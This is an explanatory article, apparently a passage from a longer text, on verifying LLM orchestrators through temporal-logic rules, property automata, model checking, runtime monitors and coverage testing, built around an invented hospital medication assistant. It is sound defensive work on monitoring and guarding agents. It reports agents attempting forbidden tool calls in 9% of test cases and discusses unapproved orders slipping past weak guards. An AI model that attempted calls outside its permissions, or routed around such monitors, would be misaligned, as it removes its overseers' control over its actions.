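# Verifying the safety of LLM orchestrators that choose components and their order at runtime

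## What is an LLM orchestrator, and what does it mean to verify one?

An LLM orchestrator is a large language model (LLM) that decides, while a task is running, which tool, program or other software agent to call next. The model receives a goal and a list of components it may call. It calls one, reads the result, picks another, and stops when it judges the task complete. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving as areas where such systems already operate. Mistakes in these areas can be hard to undo, and the paper's examples include a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorized payment.

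Verifying an LLM orchestrator means establishing that it obeys a stated rule, such as never issuing a refund before looking up the purchase. With conventional software, an engineer can start from the program text, which determines which steps can follow which. An orchestrator has no such text because the model chooses the steps one at a time as it runs. Their order can differ between two runs of the same task, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the task.

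### The orchestration loop

The model works inside a harness, the ordinary software that executes its calls and returns the results. Anything the model can call is a component: a tool, a program, another model or agent, or a request to a human. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other orchestrators follow much the same steps:

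1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available components and the user's request.
2. The model samples a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reply is either a message to the user or a request to call a component with particular arguments, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the reply is a request, the harness executes the call.
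4. The harness adds the request and its result to the history and queries the model again with the longer prompt.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further call.

The model never touches a file or a database itself. It produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into action.

According to Bolin, Codex replaces the conversation history with a shorter version when it grows too long for the model to read at once. The model then chooses its next step from a condensed account of what happened, which is a good reason to keep the record used for safety checks somewhere else. Bolin also notes that outside tool servers may announce new tools partway through a task, so safety checks have to allow for a changing list of components. A component may itself be an orchestrator. For example, OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a manager agent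 that calls specialist agents as tools and stays responsible for the final answer.

### Fixed workflows and the systems in between

In a fixed workflow, the programmer sets the order of the steps and the possible branches. A step may call an LLM, for example to summarize a document or classify a request, but the LLM's reply cannot add a step that the programmer did not provide. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, makes the same distinction between workflows, which follow predefined code paths, and agents, which direct their own use of tools.

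Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, illustrate the difference with the job of fetching eight web pages, summarizing each and writing a report. A programmer can do this with a three-line loop that visits every page exactly once. An orchestrator decides at each turn which page to fetch, whether to summarize yet and when to stop, so it can fetch one page twice and miss another. Qi and colleagues conclude that any known structure in a task belongs in code, because prompting a model that samples its control decisions can make it more likely to follow a procedure but can't guarantee that it will. They leave open-ended exploration to orchestrators. Anthropic's guide likewise reserves agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

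Many real systems fall between the two. A program can let the model choose the next stage from those the programmer wrote. It can also run a loop with a hard limit on the number of steps and let the model choose each step. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) classifies such designs by whether the structure of a run is settled before deployment, after a request arrives but before the first action, or only during execution. It counts an instruction like "if retrieval fails, retry once" as part of a fixed structure, even though nobody knows in advance whether a given run will need the retry. A system that drafts a new plan for every request is dynamic, even though the whole plan exists before the first action.

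The time at which the order is chosen determines what a verifier can inspect. A fixed workflow has a graph before deployment, and programs such as *Agentproof* (2026) can search it for forbidden orders. If the orchestrator drafts a plan, the verifier can inspect it before the first step runs. If the orchestrator chooses again after every result, the verifier can inspect only the history and the next proposed step at any point.

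### A medication assistant

An invented example makes the rest more concrete. A hospital runs an assistant that helps staff order medicines. The orchestrator can call six components:

- **Record lookup** returns the patient's weight, allergies, test results and current medicines.
- **Dose calculator** computes a dose, which replaces the current one.
- **Interaction checker** compares the drug with the patient's other medicines.
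- **Pharmacist approval** sends the current dose to a human pharmacist, who accepts or refuses it.
- **Order writer** enters an order for the current dose.
- **Notifier** sends a message to the ward.

Each run starts with a requested dose as the current dose. The harness stores the current dose, and for simplicity the order writer always uses that value.

The hospital's one rule is that the assistant must not write an order unless a pharmacist has approved the current dose. Recalculating the dose cancels the approval, and each approval covers one order.

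A fixed workflow could call the six components in the order listed every time. The hospital might still prefer an orchestrator because cases differ. One patient needs no new calculation, while another has a drug interaction that sends the dose back to the calculator and then to the pharmacist again. But an orchestrator that can choose the order of steps can also choose an unsafe one. For example, the pharmacist might approve 10 mg before the orchestrator checks the record and finds poor kidney function. The orchestrator then recalculates the dose as 5 mg and writes the order. Each step looks sensible and the history contains an approval, but no pharmacist has seen the 5 mg dose.

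### Paths, traces and rules about them

An execution path is the sequence of component calls from the start of a task to its end, such as *record lookup, pharmacist approval, order writer*. A trace is the record of one execution path, including the outcome of each call, such as *lookup returned the record; pharmacist refused; order written*. This trace breaks the hospital's rule because the pharmacist refused, but the same path would be fine if the pharmacist had approved.

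A rule can be checked against a trace only if the trace records the information the rule depends on. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) records each tool call with its arguments and result. It can therefore precisely express an airline's rule that every cancellation must come after a check, on the same reservation, confirming that the passenger has not yet flown. A list of tool names alone would show that a check came first, but not which reservation it covered or what it found.

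The hospital's rule is a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) formalizes both ideas. A finite record of a run, called a trace, can show that a safety property was violated, but not that a liveness property was. If the assistant writes an unapproved order at step seven, nothing afterwards can repair the violation, whereas a request still unanswered after an hour might get its answer in the next minute. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) accordingly defines a liveness property as one that every finite trace can be continued to satisfy.

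Small changes in wording can determine whether a rule is a liveness or a safety property. "A pharmacist must eventually review the dose" is a liveness property. "A pharmacist must review the dose before any order" is a safety property, and so is "a pharmacist must review the dose within 30 minutes", because a violation can be detected once the 30 minutes have passed.

Safety alone is also easy to achieve, because an assistant that never writes an order always keeps the hospital's rule. Dantas and colleagues therefore define a safe success rate, the share of tasks that a system completes correctly and without breaking the safety property.

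To let a computer check such rules, engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for order and timing. It adds operators such as "always", "until" and "since" to ordinary logic. "No order until approval" is a typical formula, but it is too weak for the hospital, since a single approval would satisfy it for the rest of the run. The full rule needs "since":

*Always: if the assistant writes an order, then before that step there was an approval, and since that approval there has been no recalculation and no other order.*

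A rule can also be written as a property automaton, an equivalent form that is easier to execute. It is a small state machine that reads a trace step by step and enters a violation state when a step breaks the rule. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, builds monitors from such machines, each with a finite set of states, a starting state, a transition table and an output for every state. The automaton for the hospital's rule needs three states.

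| State | Pharmacist approves | Dose recalculated | Order written |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid approval (start) | Current dose approved | No valid approval | **Violation** |
| Current dose approved | Current dose approved | No valid approval | No valid approval |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

All other events leave the state unchanged. In the run with the kidney patient, the approval of 10 mg moves the automaton to "current dose approved", the recalculation moves it back to "no valid approval", and the order moves it to "violation". The automaton stores only which of three states it is in, however long the run is.

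Writing the table also exposes a gap in the rule. If the pharmacist approves a dose, then receives the same dose again and refuses it, the first approval still stands, because under the rule only a recalculation or an order ends it. A hospital might well want the refusal to cancel the approval, but checking against the table could not reveal that.

### Testing, verification and monitoring

Once the rule is precise, testing checks whether it holds on the runs that someone has tried, verification checks whether it holds on all runs of a model of the system, and monitoring checks whether it is holding on the run now under way. Authors use these terms differently. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) counts all three as kinds of verification and calls monitoring "runtime verification".

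In testing, the developers run the assistant on, say, 500 simulated patients and feed each trace to the automaton. Any violation they find is real. If they find none, they know only that those 500 traces were free of violations, and another run on the same patients could still contain one because the same task can unfold differently each time. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this variation in its notation by labelling each trace with both the task and the attempt number.

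Verification in the narrower sense covers every run of a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system as states and transitions and is unrelated to the language model. Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of that description for a violation and, if it finds one, returns the steps that lead there. For the medication assistant as described so far, the search would be short. Nothing yet stops the orchestrator from calling the order writer first, so a model checker would report that one-step path. If a search finds no violation, the result applies to the real assistant only as far as the formal model matches it. If a real order writer sometimes entered an order twice after a network failure and the formal model left this out, the proof would remain valid, but patients could still receive double orders.

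A monitor is a program that checks a running system's steps against a rule and can warn or block. It needs only the trace so far, not a formal model of the orchestrator, so it can be used on systems whose inner workings nobody can describe. Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor should be able to return three verdicts: violated, satisfied whatever happens next, or inconclusive. Under the weak rule "no order until approval", a monitor can report permanent success as soon as the pharmacist approves. Under the hospital's full rule, the most it can report while the run continues is that nothing has gone wrong yet, because the next call might be an unapproved order. A monitor that reads the trace after each call detects an unapproved order only after the order exists. To prevent the order, the monitor has to check the proposed call before the harness executes it.

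### Possible choices and probable choices

Nobody can write down the behaviour of an LLM as a manageable set of states and transitions, so a formal model of the assistant has to replace the orchestrator with something simpler. Researchers do this in two quite different ways.

One approach is to assume that any choice is possible. At each step, the formal model lists the calls the orchestrator could make and leaves open which one it will make. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) treats LLM outputs, human decisions, clock times and the order in which agents take turns as a single undetermined sequence, and its proofs assume nothing about that sequence. A rule that holds under this assumption still holds if the LLM is confused, influenced by an attacker or later replaced, as long as the rest of the formal model stays accurate. However, Bollig warns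 that a formal model with open choices may include runs that can never occur in reality, which makes it too strict to require a property of every run.

The other way is to use probabilities. An LLM samples its output, so each possible call has some probability given the history. The usual framework is the Markov decision process. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross et al., 2026) defines it by states, actions and, for each action in each state, a probability distribution over the next state. In the paper's example, an agent on a slippery grid chooses "right" and reaches the intended square with probability 0.8. A policy fixes which action the agent takes in each state, which turns the process into a Markov chain. A program can then compute the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

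*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with an actual LLM. It describes a procedure that queries the LLM in each reachable state, follows only the action the LLM picks, and passes the resulting chain to a model checker. The procedure assumes that the LLM's choice depends only on the current state and is always the same when the random seed is fixed. An orchestrator in the loop described above bases its choices on its whole history. Verifying it this way requires either including the history in the state, which makes the number of states explode, or arguing that a summary of the history is enough.

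The two treatments can give different results for the same assistant. Suppose that when there is no valid approval, the orchestrator still proposes an order once in 10,000 choices, and the harness lets it through. Treating any choice as possible shows only that the assistant can break the rule. Assigning probabilities to the choices also shows how often it does so, and the hospital can compare that rate with the rate it will tolerate. The calculated rate holds only for the model version, instructions and mix of patients on which it is based.

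A formal model can also leave the orchestrator's choices open while assigning probabilities to tool failures and other outside events. The model checker computes the highest probability of a violation that any way of choosing could produce. Gross et al. note that policies without memory are enough to attain the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a given state. The worst case therefore also applies as an upper bound to an orchestrator that uses its whole history, as long as the model's states and outside probabilities are right.

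## How fast does the number of execution paths grow?

An orchestrator that may call any of n components at each of k steps has nᵏ possible execution paths. The first step has n options, each of which is followed by n options for the second step, and so on. The medication assistant has six components, so a ten-step run can follow any of 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 paths.

Extra steps add far more paths than extra components do. With six components and ten steps, doubling the components to 12 multiplies the number of paths by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while doubling the steps to 20 multiplies it by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

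| Steps | Paths with 6 components | Paths with 12 components |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 248,832 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 61,917,364,224 |
| 20 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 3.8 × 10²¹ |

Runs can also stop early. A harness that ends every run after at most ten steps allows 6 + 6² + … + 6¹⁰ = 72,559,410 paths, and 83% of them use all ten steps. If the harness sets no limit, the number of paths is infinite.

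Banning repeated calls greatly reduces the number of paths. If each of the six components may run at most once, the first step has six options, the second has five, and so on. Adding up the paths of every length gives 6 + 30 + 120 + 360 + 720 + 720 = 1,956. The same sum for ten components is 9,864,100. The hospital couldn't use this ban, however, because a dose sent back to the calculator needs a second approval.

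If the pharmacist accepts every dose, 41,989,216 of the 60 million ten-step paths, or 69%, bring the property automaton for the hospital's rule to its violation state. Finding this number doesn't require listing the paths, because all paths that leave the automaton in the same state can share one running total. An orchestrator that picked components at random would break the rule in more than two-thirds of runs. Unless something blocks the unsafe calls, the hospital depends on the model choosing the other 31% of paths far more often than chance.

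### Outcomes, arguments and retries

The formula nᵏ counts sequences of calls without their outcomes. A trace also includes the outcomes, so if the components have m₁, …, mₙ possible outcomes, the number of traces with k steps is (m₁ + … + mₙ)ᵏ. If the pharmacist can accept or refuse and every other component has a single outcome, the sum is 7 instead of 6, and the ten-step count rises from 60 million to 282 million. If all six components can succeed or fail, the count is about 62 billion.

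Arguments multiply the count again. If six components each accept ten different arguments, there are 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, ten-step sequences, without counting the possible outcomes of each step. Free text increases the count far more, since a 20-token message to the ward, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. The hospital's rule concerns approvals, recalculations and orders, so a verifier can ignore the wording of that message, but it would have to consider the wording under a rule about patient privacy.

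Retries create many traces even in a fixed workflow. Suppose a harness runs six steps in a fixed order and tries each step up to three times. Each step can succeed on the first, second or third attempt, so the workflow has 3⁶ = 729 successful traces. All of them follow branches that the programmer wrote.

### Sub-agents and parallel branches

A component that is itself an orchestrator has its own internal paths. Suppose the hospital replaces the interaction checker with an agent that makes five calls, each to one of four drug databases. Each use of the checker then has 4⁵ = 1,024 internal paths, and a main path that uses it twice has 1,024² (about a million) detailed versions.

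Parallel branches add execution paths because their steps can interleave in different orders. Two branches of five steps each fill ten positions. Choosing which five positions belong to the first branch determines the whole order, so there are 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 possible interleavings. Three branches of five steps each have 15! / (5! × 5! × 5!) = 756,756.

Interleavings are dangerous when the branches share data. Suppose one branch of the medication assistant gets a pharmacist's approval for a dose and then writes the order, while the other looks up the record and then recalculates the dose. Each branch is safe alone, but their steps can interleave in six ways. In two of these, the recalculation falls between the approval and the order, so the assistant writes a dose that no pharmacist has approved.

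### Combinations of failures

Components can also fail together. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) counts Kᴺ combinations for N tools with K failure modes each. The paper's example is a travel-booking system with eight tools, each either up or down, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so K has to include normal operation. By the same count, the medication assistant's six components have 64 combinations if each is up or down, and 729 if each is working, slow or down.

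Writing a separate fallback for every combination of tool failures soon becomes impractical. Bholani represents the tools as a graph in which every connection has a weight. When a tool fails, the program sets the weights of its connections to infinity and runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the route with the lowest total weight. The same calculation works however many tools fail, and the program calls the LLM only if no route remains. In 19 test scenarios, this system completed every task correctly with 9 LLM calls. ReAct, a common design in which the LLM decides every step, also completed every task correctly but needed 123 calls. A conventional fixed workflow failed silently in three scenarios.

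So handling exponentially many situations does not always take exponential work. But the lowest-weight route is guaranteed to be safe only if every route in the graph is safe. When the pharmacist is unavailable, the program finds no route to the order writer if every route runs through the pharmacist, but if somebody has added a backup route that avoids the pharmacist, the program will take it.

### How long real paths are

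The formulas matter in practice only if real runs are long. *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (Hao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports how many routing decisions an orchestrator made on three kinds of puzzle, using six LLMs. For each puzzle, one agent drafts a graph of two to nine specialist agents, and the orchestrator then chooses which of them acts next. The average was 1.3 decisions per run on an arithmetic game, 2.6 on a harder one and 7.9 on a planning puzzle. The longest run took 49 decisions. With only two options at each decision, eight decisions allow 256 routes and 49 allow about 563 trillion.

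Failed runs averaged more decisions than successful ones on all three puzzles: 1.6 against 1.2, 4.5 against 1.9, and 9.4 against 7.3. Hao and colleagues explain that an orchestrator without a valid solution keeps cycling through the agents until it reaches its step limit. Failed runs therefore tend to be the ones with the most possible paths.

Software work takes many more steps than these puzzles. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 50 bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects, with the same harness and unrestricted command-line access. The average run took 10.5 steps with GPT-5, 27.9 with Llama 3.1 70B, 53.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81.8 with Gemini 3 Pro. An orchestrator with just six components would have about 6 × 10⁶³ possible paths of 82 steps.

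Tasks are also getting longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress by public models in the skills that matter for AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents in the company's own research work rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

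Hours of human work are a poor guide to the number of calls, and so is the 50% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes it as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily outside that range. In Mehta's tests, different models needed between 10 and 82 steps on the same set of tasks, so no single factor converts hours into steps. If the number of steps did grow in proportion to task length, each doubling of the length would square the number of paths, because n²ᵏ = (nᵏ)².

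### Choosing among more components

Adding components also makes each choice harder. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, tested this on the catalogue of a workplace assistant already in use. The catalogue has 110 agents, such as an email agent or a project tracker, with 584 tools between them. The researchers gave three models between 10 and 110 of these agents and asked them to pick the right tools for a request. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and combines precision (the share of chosen tools that were right) with recall (the share of right tools that the model chose).

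The models scored above 90% at every catalogue size when the request named the tool. When it only described what the user wanted, F1 fell by 16 to 23 points as the catalogue grew. GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 58% to 42%, mostly because its recall fell from 55% to 37%.

To find the cause, Gillespie and Perry gave the model a list of 20 tools that always included the right ones. Its score still fell from 79% to 69% as the full catalogue grew. Part of the drop occurred because the average request had 1.6 acceptable tools in the small catalogue and 3.2 in the large one, and the model did not choose them all. The rest came from the model confusing similar tools, such as two email programs.

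A shortlist helps with the rest of the problem. When a separate program picked the 20 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, scores on the full catalogue rose by 10 to 11 points for all three models. On 1,435 requests from real users, the gain was 10 to 17 points. A shortlist of 20 also cuts the number of ten-step paths by a factor of about 4.5 × 10¹⁴, if the list stays the same throughout the run. But the program left the right tool off the list for about 9% of requests. If the medication assistant's shortlist left out pharmacist approval, the model would have no safe way to write an order.

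This experiment measured single choices, so it gives no failure rate for whole paths. A wrong first choice may do no harm if the orchestrator corrects it, or it may send the rest of the run in the wrong direction.

### How many paths orchestrators use

Orchestrators use very few of the paths open to them. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times per model. The ten available tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. With ten tools, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three calls. On average, ten runs of one task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences, depending on the model.

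The arguments passed to the tools varied more than the order of the tools. On a scale where 1 means identical, order scored 0.87 and arguments 0.69. Differences in arguments, such as a different date format, had no measurable effect on success, but differences in order did. In the half of the cases with the more consistent order, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% in the other half.

Mehta found slightly more variety in 8,000 runs on 200 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agents had three tools, for searching, retrieving a text and submitting the answer. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell in between. Questions with longer runs tended to have more distinct sequences.

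Some variation remained at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable token. In a smaller test at this setting, five runs gave an average of 2.3 different sequences with Llama and 1.4 with GPT-5, while Claude and Gemini repeated the same sequence every time.

Counting distinct sequences can exaggerate how much runs differ, because two runs count as different even if one only has an extra search. *GraphACM* (2026) instead merges equivalent states from repeated runs and compares the actions taken from each shared state.

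These studies used models from 2024 and 2025 and mostly short tasks, so the exact figures will not carry over to current models. They do suggest that even an orchestrator with a strong preference at each step follows its usual path less often as runs get longer. Suppose an orchestrator makes its usual choice with probability 0.97 at every step, regardless of earlier choices. It then follows its usual five-step path in 86% of runs, and ten runs produce between two and three distinct sequences on average, about as many as Mehta measured for Claude. At 50 steps, it follows its usual path in only 22% of runs. Real choices are not independent, but small chances of departing from the usual path still add up with length.

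### Common paths and rare ones

If a few paths account for most runs and those paths are correct, average reliability is high, however many other paths exist. In Mehta's tests, 82–87% of answers were correct for questions with at most two distinct sequences, compared with 41–65% for questions with four or more. Part of that gap arises because easy questions produce runs that are both consistent and correct.

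A safety rule also applies to paths that rarely occur. Suppose the medication assistant gets approval before writing the order in 9,999 of 10,000 runs, but writes the order first in the remaining one. At 500 runs a day, the hospital should expect an unapproved order about every 20 days, even with a 99.99% compliance rate.

Departures from the usual path are also more common in some cases than in others. Yagubyan found that tool order was less consistent on ambiguous requests than on clear ones, with a score of 0.79 against 0.89. In a hospital, the ambiguous cases may well be the patients with missing records or conflicting test results, for whom the pharmacist's review matters most. A skew measured on routine patients is weak evidence about these patients.

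The path an orchestrator usually takes can also be wrong. Mehta found that, depending on the model, 5.5–10% of questions produced at most two distinct sequences and a wrong majority answer. These were wrong answers rather than unsafe actions, but an orchestrator could break a safety rule just as consistently, for example by skipping the hospital's required second approval every time it handles one kind of patient.

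## How much of this space can testing cover?

Testing every ten-step path of the medication assistant once, at one run a minute, would take 115 years. Ordinary programs also have too many paths to test, so software testers count smaller parts instead. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of its branches. Testers can list these parts in advance, see which ones their tests missed, and write tests for those.

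Orchestrators have no standard list of what tests should cover. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that code coverage does not capture which tools an agent selects or how agents delegate work, and that developers rely on project-specific judgment instead. Testers also have less control than usual, because they can write the request but the model chooses which components run and in what order.

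Tests that cover every part on a complete list still leave combinations of parts untested. Suppose the hospital adds a guard to the harness. A guard is a condition that code checks before a component may run, and this one should block every order that breaks the hospital's rule. Not counting the violation state, the rule's property automaton has two states and three relevant events, so it has six transitions. A single run exercises all six: *approval, approval, order, recalculation, approval, recalculation, order*. A correct guard allows the first order and blocks the second.

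Suppose the programmer forgot that each approval covers only one order. The faulty guard also allows the first order and blocks the last, because a recalculation has cancelled the approval by then. A run can expose the fault only if it includes two orders after one approval with no recalculation in between.

### Agents, tools and handovers

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, apply the idea of coverage to systems in which several agents share the work. Their program reads the source code and draws a graph of the agents, the tools each may use, the tools each must not use and the agents to which each may hand over a task. Every item becomes an obligation, something that at least one test has to exercise. There are four criteria:

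- Reachable agents: every agent that a task can reach appears in a trace.
- Allowed tools: every agent calls each tool it may use.
- Restricted tools: for every tool an agent must not use, a trace records an attempted call, a refusal or a block.
- Delegations: every permitted handover from one agent to another takes place.

Coverage under each criterion is the share of obligations that at least one test meets. An airline's customer-service system with three agents and two tools has 13 obligations: three agents, two allowed agent-tool pairs, four restricted pairs and four handovers. The totals grow by multiplication rather than exponentially. The largest system in the study has 12 agents and 12 tools, so it has 144 agent-tool pairs, of which its design allows 12 and restricts 132.

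The researchers applied the criteria to ten systems built with OpenAI's software kit for agents, with 403 obligations in total. For each allowed tool or handover, an LLM wrote a user message that should trigger it without naming it. A program sent the message to the system and checked the trace for the expected event. If the event did not occur, the LLM received the trace and tried again, up to five attempts in total. In one system, the first agent answered three requests for help in Spanish itself instead of handing them over to the Spanish-language agent. The fourth request offered a choice between a reply in Spanish and a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and it triggered the handover.

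The tests triggered 45 of 65 allowed tool uses (69%) and 31 of 41 handovers (76%). These figures come from the paper's results. Its abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the figures in the results add up to 403 obligations. The tests reached all seven tools in the four systems where every tool was at most one handover from the first agent. Most misses involved longer routes, specialists with overlapping roles, or handover objects that the test program could not call like ordinary tools.

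These criteria don't cover the hospital's main risk, which is that the dose changes between the approval and the order. The medication assistant has one agent that may use all six components, so it has seven obligations, and any run that calls every component covers them all, even if the dose changed. The criteria also don't measure whether answers are correct. When the researchers made a tool return malformed data, the airline's agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply, and the run still passed.

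### Why a missing forbidden call proves little

To test tool restrictions, the LLM wrote requests that might lead an agent to use a tool outside its permissions. For example, a request for recent viral posts could lead a social-media agent to attempt a web search that it isn't permitted to make. A stand-in for the tool recorded and refused each attempt. The agents attempted the forbidden call in 23 of 248 cases (9%), across six of the ten systems.

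The other 225 cases do not show that the restrictions work. The request may have gone to a different agent, or the model may have had no reason to make the call. Either way, the code that should refuse the call never ran, so the trace would look the same without that code. In the airline's system, requests to change a seat went to the agent that is allowed to change seats. That routing was good, but it does not show what would happen if another agent tried to change a seat. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a restriction as exercised only if the trace contains explicit evidence of an attempt or a refusal.

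A tester can check the block itself without using the model. A script sends the forbidden call to the harness, and the test passes if the harness blocks it. The result does not depend on which model the hospital later installs.

The 23 attempts instead show how readily a particular model tries forbidden calls. They come from a single run of the experiment, in which GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, both wrote the requests and acted as the agents. The 9% is therefore a poor guide to current models.

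### Covering event orders with few tests

If a fault depends only on the relative order of two or three events, a tester does not need to test every full sequence. A sequence covering array is a set of test runs in which every possible order of any *t* different events appears in at least one run, with other events allowed in between.

For *t* = 2, two runs are enough, because any sequence and its reverse together contain every pair of events both ways round. For four events from the medication assistant, the runs could be *lookup, recalculation, approval, order* and *order, approval, recalculation, lookup*. But neither run contains the sequence that endangered the kidney patient, in which the recalculation falls between the approval and the order.

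Setting *t* = 3 closes that gap. Four events have 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ordered triples, and each run contains four of them, so the array needs at least six runs. Six are in fact enough:

| Run | Sequence of events | What the guard should do with the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order, lookup, recalculation, approval | Block |
| 2 | lookup, order, approval, recalculation | Block |
| 3 | approval, lookup, recalculation, order | Block |
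| 4 | approval, order, recalculation, lookup | Allow |
| 5 | recalculation, order, approval, lookup | Block |
| 6 | recalculation, lookup, approval, order | Allow |

Run 3 is the kidney patient's case. An orchestrator might never produce some of these sequences, so a script proposes the calls and the test records what the guard does.

The number of runs needed to cover every ordered triple grows slowly as components are added. A run in random order puts three given components in a given order with probability 1/6, so *N* random runs all miss that triple with probability (5/6)ᴺ. Six components have 120 ordered triples, so the expected number missed is 120 × (5/6)ᴺ, which drops below 1 at *N* = 27. Some set of 27 runs must therefore cover every triple. The same calculation gives 40 runs for 12 components, which have 479 million possible orders, and 76 runs for 100 components. These are upper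 limits, and a well-designed array can be smaller.

The method misses several kinds of fault. Each event occurs once per run, so the array can't expose the guard that lets one approval cover two orders. If the scripted pharmacist always accepts, no run tests a refusal. An array built for sequences of three events can miss a fault that needs four in a particular order. In run 3, a lookup separates the approval from the recalculation, so the array can also miss a timing fault that occurs only when one immediately follows the other, perhaps while the harness is still saving the approval. If the harness ends a run at the first blocked call, run 1 stops after one step and its other events go untested.

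### Coverage and regressions in repeated runs

Scripts test the harness, but the hospital also needs to know how the orchestrator behaves when it makes its own choices. *AgentAssay*, a testing program by Bhardwaj (2026), scores recorded runs on five dimensions of coverage, each from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Score | Medication example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used ÷ tools available | 5/6 if no test calls the notifier |
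| Paths | Distinct paths seen ÷ estimated number of paths | 12/18 in the case below |
| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), for s distinct states seen and a scaling constant λ | 0.63 for 50 states if λ = 50 |
| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried ÷ all extreme values | 1/2 if the tests try the calculator's lowest body weight but not its highest |
| Models | Models tested ÷ models the system should support | 1/2 if the tests use one of two models |

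The overall score is the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product, so a zero in any dimension makes the whole score zero.

Testers have to estimate the total number of paths because some have not appeared yet. Bhardwaj borrows Chao1, a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests produce *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ appear once and *f*₂ appear twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). Suppose the medication assistant's runs follow 12 distinct paths, six of them once and three of them twice. The estimate is 12 + 36/6 = 18, so path coverage is 12/18, or 67%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to about 21 and coverage falls to 61%, even though the tests have covered one more path. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall this way.

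The estimate of 18 includes only the paths this model tends to take on these test requests, and the harness may permit millions more. An unsafe path that occurs once in 10,000 runs probably won't appear in a few hundred test runs and will barely affect the estimate.

AgentAssay is mainly for regression testing, which checks whether a change to the model, instructions or tools has made the agent worse. Because one run is weak evidence, the program repeats each test and returns pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose the hospital requires an 85% success rate and 90% of test runs succeed. After 50 or 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends below 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 200 runs, the whole interval is above 85%, so the verdict is pass. When the program compares two versions, it reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and at least as large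 as a chosen minimum, such as ten percentage points.

A sequential test saves runs by checking the evidence after each one. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio of the lower rate to the higher one by 8/9. After 20 successes in a row, the ratio falls below 0.105, the stopping threshold for accepted error rates of 5% and 10%.

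In Bhardwaj's experiments with four models, sequential testing needed 22 runs, compared with 100 for a fixed plan. But every run succeeded and nobody had introduced a regression, so the reduction applies to the easiest case. Bhardwaj also compares behavioural fingerprints, which are lists of 14 numbers such as tool frequencies, run length and cost, and reports that they detect changes with 86% power. Because there was no known change to find, we can't tell correct detections from false alarms in that figure. A method tuned to find a ten-point drop is also far too coarse to check a rule that the hospital wants the assistant to follow in every run.

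Testers can reuse recorded traces when a rule changes. If the hospital decides that a pharmacist's refusal should cancel an earlier approval, it can check old traces against the revised automaton without calling the model again, provided the traces include refusals. Testing a new version of the orchestrator still requires new runs.

### How well developers test the harness

The harness is ordinary software, so the usual testing methods apply, but developers leave much of it untested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten large open-source agents, including the general-purpose assistant OpenClaw, and concentrated on harness code that depends on model output, such as code that reads a requested call and controls whether it runs. This code makes up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, so it has more decision points per line than the rest.

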